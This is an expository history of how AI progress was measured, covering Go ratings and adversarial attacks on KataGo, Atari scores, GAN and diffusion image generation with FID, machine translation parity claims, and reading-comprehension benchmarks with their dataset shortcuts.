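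*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman play, which they reached in 2017. After that, games against people were no longer useful for measuring progress. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, but an unbeaten record establishes only a minimum lead, in this case about 500 Elo points at 95 percent confidence. Its rating implied a lead of well over 1,000 points. The evidence for the rest of that lead comes from games between programs, many of them closely related.

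The difficulty in Go is that a program may improve against related programs without improving as much against other opponents. Draws are not a problem, because White usually gets 7.5 extra points and the half point prevents ties.

### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

An Elo rating also assumes that one number describes a player's strength against everyone. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed how badly this can fail. The researchers trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo. It played poorly by ordinary standards, but it could lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture it, because KataGo did not detect the threat in time.

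More computation did not remove the flaw, and the attack could still succeed when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained versions. A newly trained attacker won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers then added examples of further attacks, but another attacker still won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The extra training helped, since the original attack had won more often against the unrepaired program, but KataGo still lost in positions that people handle easily.

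KataGo still beats top players who play normally, so these results do not undo the gains of 2015 to 2017. They show that a program rated far above any human can still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

### Atari, from high scores to less practice

DeepMind's work on Atari video games began before AlphaGo. Its program DQN, presented in 2013 and extended to 49 games in 2015, learned from the screen image and the score. For each joystick action, a network estimated how many points the program would go on to score, and the program usually chose the action with the highest estimate. After each action, training moved that estimate towards the points just received plus the estimate for the next screen.

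Researchers set the score of random play at 0 percent and the score of a professional game tester at 100 percent. If random play earns 100 points and the tester earns 600, a program with 1,100 points scores 200 percent. Like the Elo rating, this scale has no fixed top. Researchers usually report the median over about 50 games, because a few very high scores can distort the average.

Programs were close to human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. In a review of his forecasts for 2017, Brundage puts the best median score at about 150 percent of human level in 2016 and 434 percent at the end of 2017. The program that reached 434 percent used far more computation and practice than earlier ones. With comparable resources, the best median was 223 percent, a gain about a quarter as large in percentage points. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher whom Brundage consulted, warned that such comparisons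 partly measure "the availability of resources to AI researchers".

The median also didn't show complete failures on individual games. Brundage had given a 70 percent chance that a program would beat people at *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2017, and none clearly did. The game gives points only after long sequences of correct moves, so a program that starts by trying things at random learns almost nothing. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human tester on all 57 games in the standard set.

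Agent57 needed the equivalent of decades of continuous play to master the hardest games, while the human tester had practised for about two hours. Researchers had become more interested in faster learning than in higher scores, and they turned to a version of the test that allows a program only about two hours of play per game. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero passed the human median on that version too.

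## Image generation by GANs, 2014 to 2019, and the change to diffusion models

Image generation is harder to score than recognition or games, because a new picture has no correct label to match and no opponent to beat. From 2014 to about 2020, the leading systems were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. Their best-known improvement came in 2018, when the main score on ImageNet pictures, where lower is better, more than halved in four months. Diffusion models, which work quite differently, overtook GANs in 2020 and 2021, and scores kept improving.

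### How a GAN works

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs. A generator network turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image *G*(*z*). A discriminator network takes an image *x* and outputs the probability *D*(*x*) that it is a real training picture. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

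Training alternates between two steps:

1. The program draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator to give the real images higher probabilities and the generated ones lower probabilities.
2. It draws new random numbers and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator gives its images higher probabilities.

Both steps act on the same quantity,

*V* = average of log *D*(*x*) over real images + average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) over random inputs.

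The first step raises *V* and the second lowers it. Early in training, the discriminator gives every generated image a near-zero probability of being real, so small changes to the generator hardly affect *V*. In practice, the generator instead maximizes log *D*(*G*(*z*)), which gives a much stronger signal.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs *p*(real)/(*p*(real) + *p*(generated)), where *p*(real) and *p*(generated) are how common the image is among real and generated pictures. An image three times as common among real pictures as among generated ones gets 0.75. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, every image gets 0.5 and neither network can improve. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only optimum, and that training reaches it if the program can adjust the distribution of images directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that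 the proof does not cover training in practice, which adjusts network weights instead.

GANs often failed in one of two ways. Training could be unstable because each network's task changes whenever the other network changes, and the pair may oscillate or collapse. The generator could also produce little besides a few kinds of image that the discriminator accepts, which researchers call mode collapse. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with 1,000 equally common combinations of handwritten digits. DCGAN, a design from 2015, produced 99 of them, and StyleGAN2, from 2020, produced 940.

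### Inception Score and FID

At first there was no good way to measure progress. The 2014 paper estimated the probability its model assigned to test images, but noted that the estimate was unreliable for data as complex as images. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) attributed the slow progress of GANs partly to the lack of a proper measure and proposed the Inception Score.

The Inception Score uses Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. It is high when the classifier is confident about what each generated image shows and the images together cover many classes evenly. With 1,000 classes, the score ranges from 1 to 1,000, and real photographs score about 233. A generator that made a single perfect image for each class would get the maximum, because the score doesn't measure variety within classes.

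*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which became the standard. A program runs real and generated images through Inception and records 2,048 numbers per image from one of its late layers. It then compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where *r* stands for real, *g* for generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better.

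With only one number per image, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose real images have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator with an average of 6 and the same standard deviation has an FID of 1. One with the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.5, because its images are too alike, has an FID of 2.25. FID therefore penalizes a lack of variety, but it cannot detect copying, so a generator that reproduced its training images would score almost perfectly.

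FID is a squared distance. If the first generator's average moves from 6 to 5.5, its error halves but its FID falls to a quarter. Halving FID is therefore easier than halving an error rate, and the two are not directly comparable.

### Better faces, 2015 to 2021

DCGAN used convolutional networks for both the generator and the discriminator. Progressive growing (2017) trained one model at increasing resolutions, so it learned the rough layout of a face before the details. StyleGAN, published at the end of 2018, added a small network that converts the random input numbers into a "style" and feeds it into the generator at every level of detail.

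No single series of FID values covers these steps, because the datasets and resolutions changed. On the face dataset released with StyleGAN, Huang and colleagues list an FID of 3.78 for StyleGAN2, and 3.92 and 4.81 for two versions of its 2021 successor. By this measure, the StyleGAN family had stopped improving. StyleGAN-XL later reached 2.19, but its discriminator used a classifier trained on ImageNet, which helps a generator match the features FID compares without making the images look better to people.

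Huang and colleagues also removed ten features from StyleGAN2, including the style network. After a short training run, the reduced version had an FID of 12.5, compared with 7.5 for the full version. The remaining network was much like DCGAN's, with a more stable training method, so the basic design had changed little in five years.

### BigGAN and the effect of scale

Generating images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes is harder than generating faces. In May 2018, the SAGAN model lowered the best FID for images of 128 by 128 pixels from 27.62 to 18.65. It used self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. That September, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which started from SAGAN's design and changed a few things one at a time.

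| Model | FID | Halvings |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAN, 256 images per training step | 18.65 | |
| 2,048 images per step | 12.39 | 0.59 |
| Layers 50 percent wider as well | 9.54 | 0.38 |
| Three further design changes | 8.51 | 0.16 |

Larger batches and wider layers thus account for 85 percent of the gain, measured in halvings of FID. This share depends on the order in which the changes are counted. A narrow model with all the other changes had an FID of 10.48, so counting the wider layers last lowers the share to 79 percent. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team also changed the learning rates and averaged the generator's weights over time, and the table includes the effects of those changes in the gain from larger batches.

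The BigGAN paper's headline comparison is between SAGAN's FID of 18.65 and the 7.4 of BigGAN-deep, a model with four times as many layers that the team added in a later version. The original BigGAN scored 9.6 at the same setting and 8.7 at its ordinary setting. Using the 8.7, the gain between May and September was about 1.1 halvings.

The settings differ because of what the team called the truncation trick. The generator receives only random numbers close to zero, which improves individual images but reduces the variety among them. The user can choose how much variety to give up, so the same model can get many different scores.

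Training each model took 128 to 512 cores of Google's TPU chips, and scale made the old instability worse. Training on ImageNet eventually collapsed, so the researchers used copies of the models saved just before the collapse. A penalty strong enough to prevent the collapse cut the Inception Score by 45 percent. On a private collection of 292 million images, training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps, which suggests that ImageNet was too small for these models.

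### Many variants, similar scores

Before BigGAN, much GAN research consisted of new formulas for the quantity the two networks compete over. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tested whether these formulas helped. They gave seven variants the same network design and tried 100 random combinations of settings for each on each of four datasets. They then retrained each variant 50 times with its best settings to see how much the results depended on chance.

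Most variants reached similar scores with enough tuning, and a supposedly worse variant could beat a better one if it was tuned much more. The researchers found no variant that consistently beat a version of the objective from the original 2014 paper. On small photographs of objects, the best newer variant did slightly better than that version, with an average FID of 55.2 compared with 58.5 (lower is better).

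"Similar" fits some of the results better than others. On photographs of celebrities, the scores ranged from 30.0 to 65.6, with the 2014 version at 55.0. One newer variant, the Wasserstein GAN, had a lower average than the 2014 version on all four datasets, although the difference on handwritten digits was well within the noise. The study also used only small images and a single network design, so it provides little evidence about the larger networks and batches that brought the gains of 2018.

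Counting papers is a poor measure of progress because a new method can set a record without being better than the old one. This can happen when a team tunes its own method for weeks but copies the old method's score from an earlier paper. The team did produce better images, but the improvement may come from tuning and computation. Lucic and colleagues recommended reporting the range of scores that a method reaches with a given tuning budget.

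The problem persisted. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) described a "plethora" of proposed formulas and tricks and reported trouble reproducing results. *StudioGAN* (2022), which presented a software library that can rebuild 30 published GANs, again identified practices that made comparisons unfair. Other subfields have also had trouble with weak comparisons.

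### How diffusion models work

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. The idea dates from 2015, but Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, were the first to get high-quality pictures from it. Their training program repeats four steps:

1. It picks a real image *x*₀ and a random step number *t* between 1 and 1,000.
2. It draws random noise ε and computes the mixture *x*_t = √*a*_t · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*_t) · ε, where *a*_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as *t* rises.
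3. The network receives the mixture and the step number, and predicts the noise.
4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise.

With the paper's values, image and noise have about equal weight at step 250, and almost nothing of the image remains by step 1,000. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it subtracts a little of the predicted noise, then adds a little fresh noise, except at the last step, when it adds none.

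Training is stable because the network's target is always the noise that the program added, whereas a GAN's generator is trained against a discriminator that keeps changing. Varied images are also easier to produce, since the network has to denoise every kind of training image, including the difficult ones. Generation is slower, because this diffusion model needed 1,000 runs of the network to make an image and a GAN needs only one.

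On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the diffusion model reached an FID of 3.17. The best GAN that also worked without class labels scored 3.26. GANs were still improving on this test, where their best score had fallen from 21.7 in about two years. On larger pictures of bedrooms, GANs remained well ahead, with 2.35 for StyleGAN against 4.9 for the diffusion model.

### Diffusion models overtake GANs on ImageNet

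A year later, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, improved the network and added classifier guidance. They trained a classifier on noisy images. At each denoising step, the program adjusts the picture slightly to raise the probability the classifier assigns to the desired class.

The table compares their best single models with BigGAN-deep. Recall estimates the share of real images that resemble something the model can produce, so higher recall means more variety.

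| Image width in pixels | BigGAN-deep: FID | BigGAN-deep: recall | Diffusion: FID | Diffusion: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.06 | 0.48 | 2.07 | 0.63 |
| 128 | 6.02 | 0.35 | 2.97 | 0.59 |
| 256 | 6.95 | 0.28 | 4.59 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 8.43 | 0.29 | 7.72 | 0.42 |

Above the smallest image size, the diffusion model needed guidance to beat BigGAN-deep. Without guidance, its FID at 256 pixels was 10.94, worse than BigGAN-deep's. Like the truncation trick, guidance improves individual images but reduces variety, and recall fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Diffusion models started with far more variety than GANs, so they could lose some. Making guidance ten times as strong lowered recall to 0.32 and worsened the FID to 9.11.

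The diffusion model's margin over the best GAN was sometimes narrower than in the table. At 128 pixels, a GAN called LOGAN had already reached an FID of 3.36. At 512 pixels, the diffusion model was clearly better only when a second model enlarged its smaller pictures, which lowered the FID to 3.85.

These diffusion models normally took 250 steps per image. With 25 steps, their FID at 256 pixels was 5.44, still better than BigGAN-deep's, but they remained much slower than a GAN. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that StyleGAN-XL and a leading diffusion model, DiT, produced comparable results, though DiT was slower and had four times as many parameters. GANs therefore lost their lead without reaching a clear limit. Huang and colleagues think GANs' reputation for being hard to train did lasting damage to GAN research.

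### Whether the trend continued

At 256 pixels, the best FID in Dhariwal and Nichol's comparison was 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, from 2018, and 3.94 for their own best combination of models, from May 2021. At that rate, FID halves about every three years. By April 2026, Yang, Geng and colleagues had measured an FID of 1.01 for BAR-L, the best existing system in their comparison in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. From 2021 to 2026, FID therefore halved about every 2.5 years.

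The field's trend continued at about the same pace after the method changed. The burst of 2018 did not last, since even a halving time of 2.5 years is far slower than one halving in four months. Scores before 2018 are too scattered to tell whether the later pace was faster than the pace before the burst. The method may be changing again. BAR-L builds pictures from discrete codes, and the best diffusion model in the comparison, RAE-XL, had an FID of 1.16.

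Image generation has also continued to get faster, an area where GANs once had a clear advantage. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reported an FID of 1.29 with a single run of the network, better than any GAN or diffusion model of 2021 at this size. That September, *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reported an FID of 1.11 with a few runs.

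### Scores better than those of real photographs

FID no longer measures much of this progress. Yang and colleagues calculated an FID of 1.68 for real ImageNet photographs that were not in the training set. Many recent generators score lower, which, if FID were still a reliable measure, would mean that their images are more realistic than real photographs. The halving time since 2021 is about the same even if the record stops at 1.56, the score of a 2024 system called MAR-H, so the continuing trend does not depend on the doubtful later scores.

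The team then trained generators to lower FID directly. One reached an FID of 0.72, but the models with the lowest FID did not produce the best pictures. Other models had a much worse FID but looked better because they were trained using newer networks than Inception to compare images. The team then averaged such distances over six networks, scaled so that real photographs scored 1. The best existing generator scored 3.04, and BAR-L, the existing system with the lowest FID, scored 3.57. The team's best model at this size scored 1.89, still clearly worse than real photographs.

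People had noticed earlier that automatic measures of image quality did not match human judgments. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) showed more than 1,000 paid participants single images from 41 generators or the training data and asked whether each was real. None of the 17 automatic measures they tested agreed strongly with these judgments in its usual form. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and tied with GANs on faces, yet GANs often had the better FID.

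The researchers traced much of the problem to Inception, which detects objects from ImageNet's classes. On portraits, the regions that most affected FID were usually outside the face. Replacing Inception with a newer network, DINOv2, made the rankings agree with human judgment. By that standard, diffusion models had improved more relative to GANs than the record of FID scores suggests.

Researchers now often add human votes to the automatic scores. Yang and colleagues, for example, showed people pairs of images and asked which they preferred. Their improved models beat the original models, but real photographs still beat the strongest generator. Voters who see only one or two pictures at a time cannot tell whether a generator keeps making the same few.

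### GANs again in 2025

Huang and colleagues returned to GANs in January 2025 with R3GAN. Its discriminator scores how much more realistic a real image looks than a generated one, instead of scoring each alone. This stops the generator from succeeding by moving all its images just past a single dividing line between real and fake. Training also penalizes the discriminator if its output changes too sharply in response to small changes in an image, whether real or generated. Training broke down early when the penalty applied only to real images.

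On the test with 1,000 digit combinations, a small network trained this way produced all of them, compared with 693 when it was trained with the same penalties but the older objective. Because the new objective was stable, the team could drop StyleGAN2's special features and use a more modern network. FID on faces fell from StyleGAN2's 3.78 to 2.75.

On ImageNet at 64 pixels, R3GAN achieved an FID of 2.09 with a single run of the network. EDM, a strong diffusion model from 2022, achieved 2.23 and needs 79 runs. R3GAN's recall was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 typical of diffusion models. Its developers have not tested it on larger ImageNet images, where diffusion models made their biggest gains. Researchers have made some use of it where data are scarce. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), for example, adapts it to generate images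 of embryos.

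## Machine translation and reading tests, 2014 to 2021

Deep learning transformed language processing later than vision or speech. Two years after AlexNet, most neural translation systems were still worse than the statistical systems they later replaced. Scores on tests of question answering and paraphrase detection did not clearly jump up to 2016. Translation improved sharply around 2016, and reading test scores rose sharply from 2018, when programs began to pass the human score on one test after another. Developers then scaled up the method behind most of those gains and produced general language models.

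### How BLEU scores a translation

Most translation records use BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, called the reference. A program works out what share of the system's words also appear in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. With *p*₁ to *p*₄ as the four shares,

BLEU = 100 × *b* × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^¼,

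where *b* is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is lower.

Suppose the reference is "The train leaves at nine" and a system writes "The train departs at nine". Four of its five words match, as do two of its four word pairs, but none of its three-word sequences do. This correct sentence would get a BLEU score of 0 on its own. Zeros are rare in practice because BLEU pools the counts over a whole test set, but good synonyms still lower the score. Even an excellent translation scores well below 100, and nobody knows the highest realistic score, so BLEU can't be converted into an error rate or a halving time.

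### Neural translation catches up

Phrase-based systems, the standard before neural networks, translated short sequences of words and joined the pieces together. A neural system instead learns the whole task from pairs of translated sentences. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe a design with three parts. An encoder turns each word of the source sentence into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. Before each output word, an attention network gives every source word a weight and computes a weighted average of their lists. A decoder combines this average with the words already written and gives each possible next word a probability. The probability of a whole translation *Y* of a sentence *X* is the product of these steps:

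*P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *X*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *X*) × *P*(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *X*) × …

The table gives BLEU scores on the 2014 test of WMT, a yearly translation contest.

| System | English to French | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| Early neural networks | 31.5 to 33.1 | 16.5 to 16.9 |
| Deep-Att, a later neural network | 37.7 to 39.2 | 20.6 |
| Google, one network | 38.95 | 24.6 |
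| Google, eight networks combined | 41.16 | 26.3 |

Google's gain over earlier neural systems was large in German but small in French, where a combination of eight Deep-Att networks had already scored 40.4. Neural translation had been catching up since 2014, but users of Google Translate saw a sudden change because the company replaced its phrase-based system with a neural one.

Wu and colleagues write that neural systems had lagged because they were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes skipped part of the sentence. Google's system split rare words into common fragments, which raised the French score from 37.9 to 38.95, and its search penalized translations that left out part of the source sentence. It also used residual connections, a technique from image recognition. Without them, networks of this type worked well with four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. Training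 one French model still took about six days on 96 graphics chips.

### Why BLEU and human raters disagreed

Google also asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 French translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Google, ordinary training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Google, further training to raise BLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |
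| Human translator | | 4.82 |

The improvement looks larger in the ratings, where the neural system closed about 60 percent of the gap between the phrase-based system and the human translator, than in BLEU, where it gained about four points. One reason is that the ratings include a human score for comparison and BLEU does not. BLEU also probably understated the improvement, because it checks only short sequences of words, which phrase-based systems produce well even when the whole sentence reads badly.

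The last round of training rewarded the network directly for higher BLEU. This raised the score by 0.81 points, but the human rating did not improve. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small to show an improvement, that the gain may have been too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU may not match what people value. They left this training out of the tests on Google's own data.

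Those tests covered six translation directions and produced the widely quoted claim that errors fell by 60 percent. The figure is based on how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new system closed, which ranged from 58 to 87 percent. Calling this a reduction in errors assumes that human translations have none, but they scored only 4.6 to 5.5 out of 6. The gap to a perfect 6 fell by 25 to 49 percent. The test sentences were also short, simple and shown without context.

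### The parity claim of 2018

Translation models improved again in 2017, when *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the Transformer. The model relies entirely on attention instead of reading a sentence word by word, and it reached a BLEU score of 28.4 from English to German. In March 2018, Microsoft announced that a system built on this design had matched human translators on Chinese news. The company had made a similar claim about speech recognition in 2016.

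*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human and machine scores. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and rated the translation from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system and a newly commissioned human translation both averaged about 69.

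Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the same translations in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, either sentence by sentence or as whole documents. The translators saw both the Chinese and the English when judging accuracy, but only the English when judging fluency.

| Text shown | Judged on | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
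|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | Accuracy | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole documents | Accuracy | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Single sentences | Fluency | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Whole documents | Fluency | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Only the first row, the condition closest to Microsoft's test, shows no significant preference for either side. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could translate the same name two different ways in one article. A rater who sees one sentence at a time cannot notice this inconsistency.

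*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) identified another problem with the test. About half of its Chinese sentences were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation was clearly better than the machine's. Professional translators also distinguished human from machine output more reliably than other raters did.

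Microsoft's result was therefore correct by its own definition, but the test was too easy and the raters saw too little of each text. The replies do not dispute that translation had improved quickly.

### Translation in 2025 and 2026

WMT has since adopted much of what the critics asked for. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used whole documents, texts originally written in the source language and professional annotators. The organizers also picked the hardest texts where they had enough to choose from. Annotators marked the errors in each passage and, for 14 of the 16 language pairs, gave it a score from 0 to 100.

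Fifteen of the pairs included a human translation. The human translation beat every machine in five: English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and Japanese into Chinese. It tied for first in Korean, and at least one machine did significantly better in the other nine. The human translation into Icelandic scored 87.5, and the best machine scored 77.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.4 into Russian, and the human translation scored 70.5. Gemini, a general language model, was the best machine or tied for best in 14 of the 16 pairs.

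By the stricter standard of the 2018 critics, machines had thus matched or passed ordinary professional translation in many languages by 2025. But the human versions had not gone through the editing that a published book gets, and a single annotator judged all the translations in two of the language pairs. A translation can also beat the human version and still be unusable. In Maasai, Gemini outscored the human version by 9.8 points to 9.6, but Kocmi and colleagues call the translations largely unusable.

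Training for a better automatic score also remained a problem. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which used automatic measures as its training reward, came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair except one, but did less well with human judges. For Egyptian Arabic, the judges gave it 3.2 points out of 100 and gave a human translator 78.5. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mistake that automatic measures can easily miss.

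Human reference translations are now losing their role as the standard for judging machine translation. *REBEAL* (2026) argues that they are no longer the best translations and that automatic measures do not detect this. For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to use no human reference in many language pairs and encouraged translators to correct machine output in the others. In an automatic ranking of that year's entries, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave these corrected translations an average rank of 1.3, against 13.3 for human translations written from scratch. The ranking cannot show whether the corrected texts were better or whether the automatic judge favours text that stays close to the source.

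*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine translations now surpass the human reference translation on measures of accuracy, but that different human evaluation methods rank the systems differently. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent reports that its previous translation model still made at least one accuracy error in 56 percent of 5,000 real-world samples.

### SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

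Systems improved at reading tests later than at translation, but they reached the human score faster. In SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a system reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and answers a question by picking out a stretch of it. The F1 score measures how much the system's answer overlaps with the correct one. If the correct answer is "in March 1912" and the system picks "March 1912", it has two of the three words and no wrong ones, which gives an F1 of 80 percent. SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions that cannot be answered from the paragraph, so a system also has to recognize when to give no answer.

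GLUE averages the scores on nine tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. SuperGLUE, a harder set of tasks, replaced it about a year later. The SQuAD scores and the human score on SuperGLUE in the table come from the AI Index (2021), Stanford's yearly survey of AI data. The last column shows how fast the error (100 minus the score) halved between the first score and the human score.

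| Test | Launched | First score | Human score | Date passed | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 67.8 (August 2016) | 91.2 | September 2018 | 13 months |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 11 months |
| SQuAD 2.0 | May 2018 | 66.3 | 89.5 | March 2019 | 6 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 13 months |

All four halving times are shorter than ImageNet's 17 months between 2011 and 2015. The comparison favors the language tests, because each series starts with a new benchmark that nobody had yet tuned a system for, whereas ImageNet's first deep network competed with methods that teams had already refined in earlier contests. The starting score also affects the halving time. The simple program published with SQuAD, which used no neural network, had an F1 of only 51, and other teams reached 67.8 within about two months.

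Scores kept rising for a while after they passed the human score. By 2020, the best F1 was 95.4 on SQuAD 1.1 and 93.0 on SQuAD 2.0, so the error on the older test had nearly halved again. The human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE came from crowd workers with brief training, not experts. Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, above the human average of 89.8, but the AI Index points out that this does not mean it did better on every task.

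### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The method behind most of these gains has two stages. The best-known example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in October 2018:

1. In pretraining, the program hides about 15 percent of the words in ordinary text, and a Transformer learns to predict them from the words on both sides. BERT's text came from books and Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all, and needed no human labels.
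2. In fine-tuning, developers add a small output layer and briefly train the whole network on labelled examples of one task. For SQuAD, this layer estimates how likely each word is to begin or end the answer.

Language researchers had few labelled examples. One GLUE task has only about 2,500 for training, compared with 1.2 million images in the ImageNet contest. Vision researchers had for years started new tasks from networks already trained on ImageNet, but language had no equivalent labelled collection. Pretraining let a network first learn grammar, word meanings and many facts from unlabelled text. The wait for this method probably explains much of language's lag behind vision.

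The effect is clearest on GLUE. The best system at launch scored 70.0, and OpenAI's first GPT model, also pretrained, scored 72.8 in June 2018. BERT reached 80.5 that October, and XLNet, which used a different form of pretraining and much more text, reached 88.4 in June 2019. Other systems had passed the first human score, on SQuAD 1.1, a month before BERT appeared.

### Shortcuts in the test data

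Models could sometimes score well on these tests without the skill the tests were meant to measure. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added to SQuAD paragraphs a sentence that resembled the question but did not change the answer. The average F1 score of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent. Many of the models had evidently been selecting answers from sentences that shared words with the question.

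Other shortcuts came from the way people wrote the tests. One common task gives a system two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. It was right 67 percent of the time on one large dataset and 53 percent of the time on another, which is part of GLUE. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. Crowd workers often wrote contradictions by adding words such as "no" or "never", and the classifier learned to spot those words.

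Pretrained models had the same weakness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested BERT on sentence pairs that shared words but differed in meaning. For example, "The lawyer was thanked by the banker" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the banker". BERT got 84 percent of the standard test right, but less than 10 percent on most types of pair where the shared words suggested the wrong answer.

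Models therefore passed the human scores earlier than they would have on tests without such shortcuts. Pretrained models also improved on many different tasks at once, so the shortcuts do not explain the whole gain.

### From fine-tuned models to general ones

Developers next made the pretrained models much larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion adjustable weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and learned to predict the next word in 570 gigabytes of text. It could attempt a new task from a written instruction and a few examples, without fine-tuning. It beat specially trained models on some tasks, but not on SuperGLUE or SQuAD 2.0. With a few examples per task, it scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, about the same as the fine-tuned BERT models had scored at the test's launch.

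The older tests measured one skill at a time, so researchers built broader ones for language models. MMLU, released in September 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. GPT-3 answered 43.9 percent correctly, and GPT-4 answered 86.4 percent correctly in March 2023. The error rate halved about every 15 months, close to the pace on SQuAD 1.1 and SuperGLUE, even though the questions covered a much wider range of material and the models had not been fine-tuned for the test.

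## Growth of training compute after 2012 and its later revision

GPT-3 and other language models of the time improved partly because developers trained them with far more computation. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, had been growing quickly across AI since about 2010. It is an input to AI progress, so this case, unlike the other six, has no test score. The case belongs here because OpenAI reported in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, and many people took this as a sign that AI itself was speeding up. Later counts confirmed the acceleration but put the doubling time near six months. They also showed that growth among the largest models slowed around 2018.

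### OpenAI's estimate of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Moore's law would have given a 7-fold rise. The main chart, titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers about 15 systems. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail to estimate that compute.

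The chart therefore tracks the experiments that used the most compute and is a poor guide to typical research. Important work often used much less. By OpenAI's count, training the original Transformer took about 1/20,000 as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

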